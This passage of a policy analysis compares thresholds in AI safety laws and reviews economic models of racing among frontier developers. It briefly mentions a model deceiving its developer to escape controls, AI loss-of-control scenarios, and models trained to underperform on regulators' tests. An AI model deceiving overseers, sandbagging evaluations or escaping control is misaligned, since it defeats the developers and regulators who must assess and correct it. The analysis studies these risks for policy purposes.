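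| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of general-purpose models | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | The Act does not require one | August 2025 |

John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) compares the three state laws and defends mandated transparency as the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That is a good reason to let companies write their own frameworks. But the thresholds that decide which companies must write one are also prescriptive rules, with fixed numbers that only a legislature can change.

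### Europe's lower line

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, its term for severe and wide-reaching harm, if training it took more than 10^25 operations, regardless of the developer's revenue. A developer can rebut this by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and regulators can designate a model below the threshold if they consider it a systemic risk. The European Commission can change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, whereas California's technology department can only recommend that the state legislature make a change.

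Small companies get other kinds of relief under the AI Act. Under Article 99, a company that breaks the rules on high-risk products normally risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever is lower, so a company with €5 million in revenue risks at most €150,000. This avoids the problem the GDPR created for small app developers by setting the maximum fine at €20 million or more, regardless of company size. Small companies can also use simpler technical documentation and have priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can develop a product under a regulator's supervision. These last two measures are compliance support, since the duties remain.

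In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a simplification package that would extend several of these benefits from companies with fewer than 250 employees to companies with fewer than 750. Companies that build products would benefit most. A laboratory with 300 employees and a model trained with more than 10^25 operations would still have to deal with the rules on systemic risk.

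### Spending as the federal measure

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026, keeps the 10^26 threshold but drops the revenue test. Its two higher tiers, for "large" and "very large" frontier developers, are based on how much a company and its affiliates spent on AI development over the preceding 36 months (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Licensed outside organizations would assess whether the very large developers' frameworks and practices keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

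The bill was not law in early December 2026. A revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

A spending measure covers a company that has raised a lot of money but sold nothing. Adding up three years of spending also makes it harder to avoid a higher tier by moving a large purchase from December to January. The weakness is that somebody must decide what counts as AI development. A company that designs chips, runs a search engine and trains models can assign the same engineer's salary to any of the three.

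### What each measure captures

Compute has one great practical advantage, which is that a developer can estimate it before training begins. For most language models the number of operations is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters in use at a time and D the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training data. Nobody can calculate in the same way whether the finished model will be able to help design a pathogen.

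The specific threshold, 10^26, is harder to defend. President Biden's administration chose it for an executive order in October 2023, when no model on the market had reached it. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to pass it, in February 2025. The Center for Data Innovation finds no strong technical basis for the number and objects that a rule for a handful of systems will soon cover many more. It cites Epoch AI's projections that roughly 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

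This objection depends on what the threshold is for. If it is meant to identify the leading models, 200 is far too many. If it is meant to address catastrophic risk, the growing number of covered models is a problem only to the extent that many of them are harmless. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is still dangerous when 199 others can do the same, although its marginal risk may be smaller.

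The opposite error is more worrying. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training. If, for illustration, the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds a year, a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train in 2025 could be matched in 2027 with about 2.2 × 10^25, which is below all three state thresholds. Newer reasoning models also do much of their computing when they answer a question, which a count of training operations leaves out.

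Lowering the threshold would cover more such models. But David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in November 2026 that the 10^25 threshold in Anthropic's leaked draft bill could burden smaller developers and favor richer ones. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his estimate that leading models use about 10^27 operations. If that estimate is right, SB 53's threshold is already only a tenth of what leading models use.

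As computing gets cheaper, a fixed sum buys more of it, so a $100 million training-cost threshold exempts increasingly capable models unless legislators lower it. California's vetoed 2024 bill, SB 1047, combined a cost test with a compute test. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) article on state bills reports the criticism that such a test could cover routine development while missing smaller models that reached worrying capabilities more efficiently.

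A model's cost is also hard to assign. Appenzeller and Perault imagine a developer that spends $10 million refining a model on which another company had already spent $40 million. The refined model cost either $10 million or $50 million, depending on whether the earlier spending counts. They also estimate that up to 90 percent of the cost of developing a model comes before the final training run, in experiments, data preparation and failed attempts. A company near a cost threshold could stay under it by calling an expensive early run an experiment.

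Revenue is much easier to check, because companies already calculate it for tax authorities and investors. Brookings researchers report a worry that companies will restructure to stay under the $500 million line, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* mentions the same worry about compute. Splitting a company in two would not work by itself, since SB 53 adds the revenue of affiliates. Delay is a bigger weakness. The law uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a laboratory that made its first sale in January 2027 and earned $3 billion by December would not count as large until January 2028, and could release several generations of models before then.

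A model's measured capability is the criterion closest to what legislators care about. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, develop a definition that tracks dangerous capabilities and changes with the technology. But somebody has to test a model to find out whether the duty to test it applies. A developer can also make a model look weaker by testing it carelessly or by training it to do badly on the questions regulators use.

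A cheap screening test would reduce the compliance cost of a lower compute threshold. In a hypothetical case, the lower threshold covers 200 models and the full duties cost $5 million per model, or $1 billion in all. If every model instead takes a $50,000 screening test and only the ten that show dangerous capabilities face the full duties, the total falls to $60 million ($10 million for screening and $50 million for the duties). The saving is worthwhile only if the test seldom misses a dangerous model, because one missed model could cause losses far greater than the $940 million saved.

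### Revenue, risk or the whole company

Appenzeller and Perault argue for a revenue threshold because they think the other measures fail to separate startups from large platforms. A startup may need to train an expensive model to compete, and it has few people to spare for compliance until the model earns money. A company with high revenue has succeeded in the market and can hire lawyers and auditors. Appenzeller and Perault warn that a low threshold would still cover young companies, citing a Colorado proposal that set it at $5 million. One alternative they mention is a Texas proposal with a threshold of $100 billion, which would exempt a company earning $90 billion a year.

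Andreessen Horowitz's argument is convincing about which companies can afford to comply. It does not show that companies below the line build safer models, but the firm's case doesn't depend on that, because it would rather regulate harmful uses of AI than AI development. The firm also invests in startups, so it benefits when they have fewer legal duties.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), one of the trade groups whose letter asked California to focus on model risk, starts with how dangerous a model could be rather than what its developer can afford. CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) repeats the point that small entities can develop "hugely influential and potentially risky models". This is true of any small company that can get enough compute, and will become true of others as training becomes more efficient.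 However, CCIA also opposes mandatory audits and wants less disclosure of confidential information. Its point about small developers could equally be used to argue for extending the duties to them or for weakening the duties for everyone.

A Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper finds serious objections to the two usual options, regulating models and regulating their uses, and argues for regulating the company that develops the technology instead. Many of the relevant precautions apply to a whole company. One security team may guard the weights of all its models, and a reckless manager can cause trouble with any of them. A regulator that looks at the whole company also doesn't have to decide whether a modified model is a new one, or which of several training runs produced it.

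Total spending on AI research and development fits this approach well because it reflects what a company is trying to build before the product exists. But it still measures size, so a company that reaches a dangerous capability cheaply, perhaps by copying methods that others paid to discover, stays below a spending threshold for the same reason it stays below a compute threshold.

### Three cases that test the lines

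A laboratory that has raised $3 billion, trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and sold nothing would count as a small frontier developer under all three state laws. Yet it could easily afford to meet the full duties, and its model may be as dangerous as any other. It would not even have to produce a release report until it made the model available to others.

The laboratory's main remaining duty under SB 53 is to report critical incidents, most of which by definition involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. One exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that shows a material increase in catastrophic risk. Apart from these reports, the state would learn nothing about how the laboratory protects its weights or supervises the model internally, although thieves can steal an unreleased model and a developer can lose control of one. Revenue is plainly the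 worst available measure in this case. New York's original test would have counted the laboratory's spending, and the FRONTIER Act's measure would too.

DeepSeek's V3 was among the most capable open-weight models of its day, but its training compute fell below both the American and European thresholds. According to the company's December 2024 technical report, V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula above, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the American threshold and a third of the European one. SB 53 places no duties on a company whose models all stay below its compute threshold, whatever the company's revenue.

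Lowering the compute threshold to 10^24 would have covered V3, but also many models that nobody considers dangerous. The EU's power to designate individual models handles cases like V3 better, if officials notice the model early enough. They would have to designate an open-weight model before its release, because a later designation can't recall the copies. If capability testing showed that a model like V3 was too weak to cause a catastrophe, the existing threshold would have correctly excluded it, though a model trained with the same compute two years later might be capable enough to cause one.

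In the last case, someone downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and spends $1,000 on training it further. SB 53 adds the original run to the later training, so the modified copy is a frontier model. But its definition of a frontier developer requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold, and $1,000 worth is not enough. This wording suggests that SB 53 does not cover people who modify existing models.

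The FRONTIER Act may be broader. The summary from Trahan's office also counts computing power from the original run and any substantial modification, but it defines a frontier developer as any entity that has trained such a model, without specifying whose computing power was used. If further training counts as training the model, a hobbyist who does it could have the same basic duties as a laboratory that spent hundreds of millions of dollars.

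Distilled models are even harder to cover. A distilled model learns from a larger model's answers, and its own training may take little computation, so a count of the operations used to train it can leave out the larger model's training entirely. New York's original $5 million threshold for distilled models would have covered some of them, but not the DeepSeek model built on Llama, whose final training run cost less than $1,000.

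CCIA wants the law to clarify that a developer's obligations don't cover models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified. This is reasonable for the original developer, which may never learn that the modified copy exists. But SB 53 also appears to exclude the parties that modify models, so under CCIA's proposal nobody would have a duty to test or report on the modified model.

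## Whether more competitors means less safety

The race argument is that a newcomer can raise catastrophic risk without doing anything dangerous itself, if its arrival makes other developers less careful. The formula ΔR ≈ a·Δn − b·Δs leaves out this effect that the number of competitors has on existing developers' care.

The argument needs three premises. The first is that developers gain an advantage by getting ahead of their competitors. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) offers several reasons why they might. An early product collects data from its users, which improves the next version. A laboratory with the best internal models can use them to build better ones faster. Customers also find it hard to leave an assistant that has learned their habits.

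The second premise is that taking care slows a developer down. Testing takes time, staff and chips that could go into a stronger model. But some kinds of care help a product sell. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) gives the example of self-driving cars, which people are unlikely to buy unless they are both capable and safe. Customers have less reason to pay for protection against a rare catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people.

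The third premise is that each developer bears only part of the harm it risks. A company that causes a catastrophe can lose everything it owns, but it doesn't bear the losses of its rivals or the public. If it did, it would take all of the harm into account, no matter how many competitors it had.

### A race with one decision

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) turns these premises into a simple model that much later work builds on. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Capability usually decides the race when μ is large, but a team can win by taking fewer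 precautions when μ is small.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e, which the paper calls enmity, is 0 if the team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, not even their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε, but only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n when there are n teams. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

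s·e/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(e·n)

If this is more than 1, the team chooses complete safety. A team gains the same amount from cutting corners however many rivals it has, but the drawback shrinks as the number of rivals grows, because a team that will probably lose has less reason to worry about what its own AI would do.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know every team's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two sets of illustrative values.

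| What teams know | Fierce rivalry, skill matters less (e = 1, μ = 2): 2 teams | Same: 5 teams | Milder rivalry, skill matters more (e = 0.5, μ = 5): 2 teams | Same: 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger. In the exception, the chance of disaster falls from 3 to 1 percent because only weak teams take risks when they can't see their rivals, and the best of five teams is seldom weak. Information about rivals usually increases the danger, since a team that sees a close rival has a stronger reason to hurry.

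When capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level is Δ/e, capped at 1 (complete safety), where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. A third team that is far behind therefore doesn't affect the leader's safety. Extra teams raise the risk in the table because every team's capability is drawn from the same range, so a newcomer is as likely as any other team to rank near the top. With capabilities between 0 and 2, the leader's average lead is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five.

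*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) reaches a similar result for teams that copy whichever strategy has earned the most. A team that ignores safety works v times as fast as a careful one but loses everything with probability p. When the prize is close, the teams do better as a group by being careful if p is above 1 − 1/v, but with two competitors, care spreads only if p is above 1 − 1/(3v). If careless teams are 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. When p is between them, carelessness spreads even though everyone would gain from care.

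Adding teams raises the upper limit, because a larger group is more likely to include one careless team that wins. Below the lower limit, Han and colleagues find that speed is better for the group and regulation would do harm. But they count only the developers' gains and losses, so this finding does not justify risking other people's lives.

### What a month of delay is worth

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the pressure on AI laboratories to hurry. It covers the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses the best human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. If it spends a smaller share, it advances more slowly, and safety researchers have longer to learn before each new level of capability.

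Gan measures danger as hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has occurred yet. A hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to 12 percent over a year, which corresponds to an 11 percent probability of catastrophe. In equilibrium, a laboratory accepts one more month of delay only if the month is worth at least

Nr + κ(N − 1) · Π/(Π + NB)

The worth of a month is the amount by which total hazard would fall if every laboratory took one month longer. The symbols mean the following:

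- N is the number of laboratories.
- r is the monthly discount rate, which is what a laboratory loses by receiving its income a month later.
- Π is the prize for becoming the commercial leader.
- B is the value each laboratory has even if a rival wins the prize.
- κ is the advantage of a head start. Arriving a month before a rival multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating it by about 1 + κ.

The formula comes from comparing what a laboratory gains and risks by arriving a month sooner. It gains r from being paid earlier, and it takes some of its rivals' chances of winning the prize, a gain worth κ(N − 1)/N times the prize's share of the industry's value, Π/(Π + NB). Arriving sooner also adds hazard. A laboratory that slows down alone removes only one Nth of the total danger, so it will wait only if a month's delay is worth N times its private gain.

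If a rule slowed every laboratory equally, none would lose ground to a rival, and a month's delay would remove the full amount of hazard. The laboratories would then jointly accept any month's delay worth at least r.

Gan sets r at 0.25 percent and κ at 7.5 percent a month, and makes the prize three times as large as B. With these values, a laboratory one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with a third if all three are level. The results below assume that every laboratory spends 5 percent of its computing power on safety. The private gains follow from the paper's formula, though its list of results doesn't include them.

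| | Private gain from arriving a month sooner | Required worth of a month | Computing power spent on capability | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories | 2.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
| Three laboratories | 2.75% | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Four laboratories | 2.7% | 10.6% | 95% | 81% |
| Three under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

These probabilities come from an illustrative scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75 percent for three laboratories from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three racing laboratories would use half their computing power for capability. If the starting figure is 25 percent instead, a month must be worth 1.7 percent for three laboratories, down from 8.3 percent, and a common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe to about 4 percent.

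The private gain hardly changes with the number of laboratories. The amount a month must be worth rises mainly because Gan holds the total danger constant and divides it among more laboratories, so each can remove less of it by slowing down. This assumption isolates the effect of competition, but it leaves out the danger that an actual new laboratory would add.

Gan therefore tries a second version, in which every laboratory carries a fixed amount of hazard. A month must then be worth 7.5 percent with two laboratories, 8.3 with three, 8.0 with four and 7.5 with five. With more than three laboratories, each may slow down a little because it is less likely to win the prize. Total risk still rises with each added laboratory in the cases Gan calculated, from one to five, because a catastrophe can start in more places. Gan presents this as a numerical result that may not hold for other values.

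If every laboratory immediately publishes all its findings about capability, none can get ahead and the race disappears. Each laboratory's research moves all of them forward together, so a laboratory accepts any month worth at least r, as it would under a common rule. Real releases fall well short of this because they come after a delay, leave out some of the research and also reach foreign competitors.

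### When cheaper computing power lowers safety

A law that cuts compliance costs changes what developers pay, and neither Gan nor Armstrong and colleagues include prices. Jensen and colleagues do. Their developers buy computing power and divide it between performance (Xp) and safety (Xs):

p = B · Xp^β

s = A · Xs^α · p^(−θ)

Here p is performance and s is the odds that the developer avoids a disaster, so s = 9 means odds of nine to one, or a 90 percent chance. The exponents β and α describe how quickly performance and safety improve with more computing power. A and B measure how productive the developer is at each (this B is unrelated to Gan's). θ is the strength of the trade-off between safety and performance, and if it is positive, more capable systems are harder to make safe. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of the total performance of all competitors.

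If computing power becomes cheaper and a developer doubles the amount it uses for both performance and safety, the odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the developer starts with a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster. If θ is 2, the chance falls to 86 percent, because the extra performance creates more danger than the extra safety work removes. If θ is 0.5, the chance rises to 91 percent. In general, more expensive computing power makes identical developers safer only if θ is greater than α/β. Jensen and colleagues found no exceptions when they solved the model by computer for many combinations of values, but they did not prove the result.

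A small discount on computing power for one developer reduces safety unless θ is low, because the recipient puts much of the extra computing power into performance. A very large discount increases safety, because the other developers can hardly compete, so the recipient can win without hurrying and use its cheap computing power for safety. As the price approaches zero, the chance of a safe outcome approaches 100 percent. This assumes that the recipient cares only about winning. A developer that wanted powerful AI as soon as possible would keep hurrying even without rivals.

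Jensen and colleagues then make one developer twice as productive as the other and halve the price for one of them. When θ is high, helping the laggard reduces safety more than helping the leader, because it narrows the gap and both developers cut corners on safety to get ahead. When θ is very high, helping neither is safest. When θ is low and either developer can cause a disaster, helping the laggard is better, because the developer that is behind is most tempted to neglect safety. Jensen and colleagues think a strong trade-off is probably more likely.

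Subsidizing a developer that is only somewhat more concerned about safety than its rivals often makes the outcome worse, because the rivals respond by cutting corners. If only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, subsidizing the more concerned developer becomes the better choice once its rivals badly underestimate how hard safety is. A startup's sincere interest in safety is therefore a weak reason to expect that helping it will reduce risk.

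### Dividing the industry, and waiting for rivals

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, examine how spreading a fixed pool of resources over more companies affects the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each company divides its resources between speed and safety. With more companies, the industry as a whole moves resources from safety to speed, and the race becomes faster and more dangerous.

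When the number of companies exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though they expect to lose from AGI on average. Dziuda explains in an article from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "suicide region", which grows as the potential catastrophe gets worse. Greater danger does not deter companies in that region, though well-designed liability can.

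When there are few competitors, giving each company more resources may make the race safer, because a company under less pressure spends some of those resources on safety. Dziuda suggests policies that limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. Exempting small developers to encourage more of them to enter would do the opposite. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public project could improve the outcome by encouraging private companies to slow down, so the effect of another competitor depends partly on how it behaves.

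In most of these models, firms choose a development speed once and keep to it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment and respond to each other. Safety knowledge improves at a constant speed g, on a scale where a firm's maximum development speed is 1. Disaster is impossible while the more advanced firm stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster may end both firms' profits.

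Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, β the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's, and λ a measure of how dangerous it is for both to race. (These are not the α and β of Jensen and colleagues.) There are three possible outcomes:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may either race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects of the other.
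- If λ is above (1 − g)α, keeping pace can last and permanent racing can't.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the dividing lines are 0.5 and 1. Danger can therefore make firms more cautious, unlike in the suicide region. One reason is that both firms earn profits as long as no disaster happens, so each has something to lose even if it isn't ahead.

When the firms do keep pace, a firm that is behind still develops as fast as it can, and the leader may wait for it. The trailing firm's speed is harmless in the model because only the more advanced firm's capability creates danger. But if the leader is already far beyond what safety knowledge can handle, it keeps racing to protect its lead.

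Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide new capabilities before deploying them. In the middle range, firms then keep holding back only if the delay is short, because a firm that hides its progress for longer can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that information increases danger, but the teams in their model can't react to one another. Real laboratories release a series of models and watch their competitors, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption is more realistic in this respect.

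This is a reason to keep reporting duties for small companies near the frontier. A leader has less reason to wait if it cannot tell how far an exempt startup has progressed. However, SB 53's reports on internal use go to the state, so they would reassure competitors only if the state shared enough of what it learned.

Competition can also make companies wait too long to release a product. Choi and colleagues model two firms that each decide whether to release now or later. When early release brings an advantage, both may release too soon. But when testing reveals little and the two products are likely to share the same flaws, each may hold back and let the other find out whether the product is safe. The model assumes a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further harm, so it fits a faulty chatbot better than an irreversible catastrophe.

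### Whether followers press the leaders

Most companies that would benefit from lower compliance costs are behind the leaders, but the models mostly add competitors who are level with the leaders. A newcomer in Gan's model has as much computing power as each existing laboratory. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, it has the same chance as any other competitor of being the most capable. Jensen and colleagues include a laggard, but developers can't enter or leave their model, so it can't show whether lower costs would bring in more developers.

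A laboratory puts considerably less pressure on the leaders when it is far behind them. In Gan's contest formula, with the paper's values, a third laboratory a year behind two level leaders adds about 8 percent to what each leader gains from better odds of winning. With three level leaders, a fourth laboratory a year behind changes that gain by less than 1 percent, because the leaders are already competing with one another.

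Followers could even slow the race by making the prize smaller. If customers can soon get a model that is almost as good for much less money, being first is worth less. When Gan cuts the prize from half of the industry's value to a quarter and keeps κ the same, the probability of catastrophe with three laboratories falls from 75 to 49 percent. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) finds a similar effect when the winner of Armstrong and colleagues' race must give part of its prize to good causes. The leader takes more care because the difference between winning and losing is smaller.

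But followers might also make leaders hurry. If a cheap imitation of a laboratory's best model appears after six months, the laboratory may need to release its next model sooner to keep its customers. Gan's model leaves out this pressure because its laboratories earn nothing from customers during the race. Whether followers speed up or slow down the leaders is an open question that probably matters more for compliance relief than the effect of adding a fourth equal laboratory.

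A cut in compliance costs also differs from a discount on computing power because it mostly saves a fixed sum, while the discount grows with every chip a company buys. Suppose a startup that spends $100 million on computing power saves $1 million on compliance and uses it all to improve performance. In Jensen and colleagues' equations, with β at 0.5, its chance of beating an equal rival rises from 50 to 50.1 percent. A saving of this size should have almost no effect on how hard either company races.

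Saving time could matter more. If a law made large laboratories wait three months for permission to release a model but exempted small ones, it would raise an exempt laboratory's odds of beating each large rival by about 25%, assuming Gan's value for κ. SB 53 requires no such wait, so its exemption gives small laboratories little head start.

An exemption from a strict safety standard could also help a less careful company win. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, suppose a rule holds the leader's safety at 0.8 while an exempt rival chooses 0.2. If the leader's capability is 1.5 and the rival's is 1.0, their scores (capability minus safety) are 0.7 and 0.8. The rival wins, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent instead of 20 percent. Exempting a capable startup can do more harm the stricter the law is, so this danger is also limited under SB 53, which contains no such standard.

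Gan estimates that if only one of three laboratories slowed to the pace a common rule would set, the other two would cut the share of their computing power devoted to capability from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 percent. That is about a quarter of the improvement expected from a rule that applied to all three. The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 does not limit speed, so Gan expects it not to change the race.

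Compliance support does better under competitive pressure because it makes safety work cheaper without making carelessness more rewarding. The closest comparison is Gan's calculation of what happens when safety research becomes 25 percent more productive at every laboratory. If the laboratories kept their previous speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. Because they feel safer, they speed up, and it falls only to 66 percent, which is still about three-quarters of the benefit. Support that reached only small companies would reduce the risk less, since the laboratories creating most of the danger would not receive it.

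The race models fit frontier startups best and barely apply to product builders. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies product builders, such as travel agencies with chatbots, that compete with each other while using the same provider's model. Competition generally leads them to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's combined profits, because a company with fewer costly accidents can take business from its rivals. The paper covers ordinary failures, such as bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, but excludes catastrophic risks. Those risks depend mainly on the provider, which may spend too little on safety because the companies that rent its model don't pay it for the full benefit of that spending.

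## When one failure is enough, and when all must fail

Even if competition changed nobody's behavior, the number of developers would still affect the risk of catastrophe. Whether adding developers raises or lowers that risk depends on how many have to fail before the harm occurs. Opponents of relief usually think of harms that a single failure can cause, while supporters tend to think of harms that happen only when nobody is left to prevent them.

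### Two formulas

Suppose that one careless developer is enough, and that each of n developers has an independent chance p of causing a catastrophe in a given year. All of them avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of a catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1 percent, this comes to about 5 percent for five developers and 18 percent for twenty. Over ten years, it comes to about 40 percent for five and 87 percent for twenty. Twenty developers would be as safe as five only if each cut its yearly risk from 1 percent to about 0.25 percent.

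If the harm happens only when every developer fails, its chance is

p^n

With p at 10 percent, the chance is 10 percent for one developer, 1 percent for two and 0.1 percent for three.

As more developers are added, the reduction in risk from each one under the second formula shrinks much faster than the increase from each one under the first. Under the second formula, a second developer removes 9 percentage points of risk and a third removes only 0.9. Under the first formula, the twentieth developer still adds 0.8 points, almost as much as the first developer.

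Suppose both dangers exist and are equally bad. Each developer has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe alone and a 10 percent chance of a failure that matters only if all the others fail too. The two risks add up to about 11 percent with one developer, 3 percent with two, 5 percent with five and 18 percent with twenty. If the chance of causing a catastrophe alone were 0.1 percent, the total would be lowest with three developers. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why a good argument against monopoly may not justify moving from five developers to twenty.

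Developers also differ in how careful they are. If four developers each have a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a fifth has a 5 percent chance, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is 5.4 percent. Halving the risk at all four careful developers lowers that to 5.2 percent, while halving it at the careless one lowers it to 2.9 percent.

### Weakest links and best shots

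*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) gives a general economic account of such situations. It deals with public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped to provide them. Economists usually assumed that a community gets the sum of what its members contribute. Hirshleifer added two other rules, under which the community gets only the smallest contribution (a weakest-link good) or only the largest (a best-shot good).

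Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the rules with a city's defense. A single wall is a weakest-link good because attackers can cross it at its lowest point. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, its defense is a best-shot good.

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies the same distinctions to AI. It treats basic safety and monitoring as a weakest-link problem, because unsafe development in one country can endanger the rest. A new method for verifying that a system is safe would be a best-shot good, because everyone could use it once one group found it. Common testing standards need contributions from many developers, and they fail if companies move to places with lighter rules.

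People are most tempted to leave the work to others when a good is best-shot. They are less tempted when it is weakest-link, because nobody else can make up for a missing contribution. Experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed both predictions.

The weakest-link result is less reassuring when care costs some members more than others. In Varian's model, the member with the highest cost of care, relative to what it gains from success, sets the level of care for everyone. Suppose a developer that puts effort x into care fails with probability e^(−x), and each unit of effort costs a share c of what the developer would lose in a failure. On its own, the developer would add effort until e^(−x) = c, so it would choose a failure rate of c.

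If three developers have c values of 2, 5 and 20 percent, a weakest-link system fails 20 percent of the time and a best-shot system fails 2 percent of the time. Adding a fourth developer would raise the weakest-link rate if its c were above 20 percent, lower the best-shot rate if its c were below 2 percent, and otherwise change neither.

This is an argument for compliance support. If free testing and advice lowered the third developer's c from 20 to 5 percent, the weakest-link system would fail 5 percent of the time. Giving the same help to either of the other developers instead would not reduce the failure rate. An exemption would not lower c. Varian shows that holding members liable only when they fall below a legal standard of care can bring a weakest-link system to the best level for society, while making them pay for every failure, however careful they were, generally cannot.

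### Which harms follow which rule

One failure is enough to release a weapon design. If one developer publishes a model that gives usable instructions for making a pathogen, the other developers' caution does not undo the release. The theft of dangerous model weights works similarly. If three laboratories hold equally useful weights and a thief has a 20 percent chance of breaking into each, the thief has a 49 percent chance of getting into at least one. If splitting effort across three targets lowers the chance to 10 percent per laboratory, the total is still 27 percent.

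*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, gives two reasons to doubt that merging laboratories would solve the security problem. A single project might provoke earlier and more serious attacks, and a very large one has more people and buildings to protect. A reader commenting on the paper on the forum LessWrong objects that the security of several projects "ends up being that of the weakest link". The objection is strongest when the projects have similar models, because a thief gains much less from a poorly guarded laboratory that is two years behind.

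*Loss of control* could fit either case. An AI system that escapes its developer may do irreversible harm before anyone can respond, in which case one failure is enough. But other developers' systems might detect and stop it, in which case all of them must fail too. If there were three such systems and each independently failed half the time, one escape in eight would become a catastrophe.

Perhaps only the winner of the race could cause a disaster, as in one version of the model by Jensen and colleagues. The overall risk is then the average of the developers' risks, weighted by their chances of winning. Suppose four developers have a 1 percent risk each, and a newcomer with a 5 percent risk has a 10 percent chance of winning. The newcomer raises the overall risk from 1 to 1.4 percent. If any developer can cause the disaster, the newcomer raises the overall risk from 3.9 to 8.7 percent.

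The *failure of a service that everyone uses* is the clearest case in which having more providers reduces risk. A hospital that can switch among three AI providers loses service only if all three fail, provided that any one of them can handle the work of all three. If each provider independently has a 10 percent chance of failing, the chance of losing service is 0.1 percent. It rises to 2.8 percent if two working providers are needed to handle the work.

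*Defense against attacks* combines the rules. Finding a software flaw or designing a vaccine is a best-shot task, so more developers means more chances to succeed. But every hospital and power company that uses the software must then install the repair. A new developer can add both danger and protection. Suppose each developer has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a 10 percent chance of finding, in time, a technique that removes the danger for everyone. The risk of catastrophe is 0.9 percent with one developer, rises to about 3.3 percent with nine, and falls to 2.2 percent with twenty. If newcomers are less likely than the leaders to find the technique, it takes more developers before the risk starts to fall.

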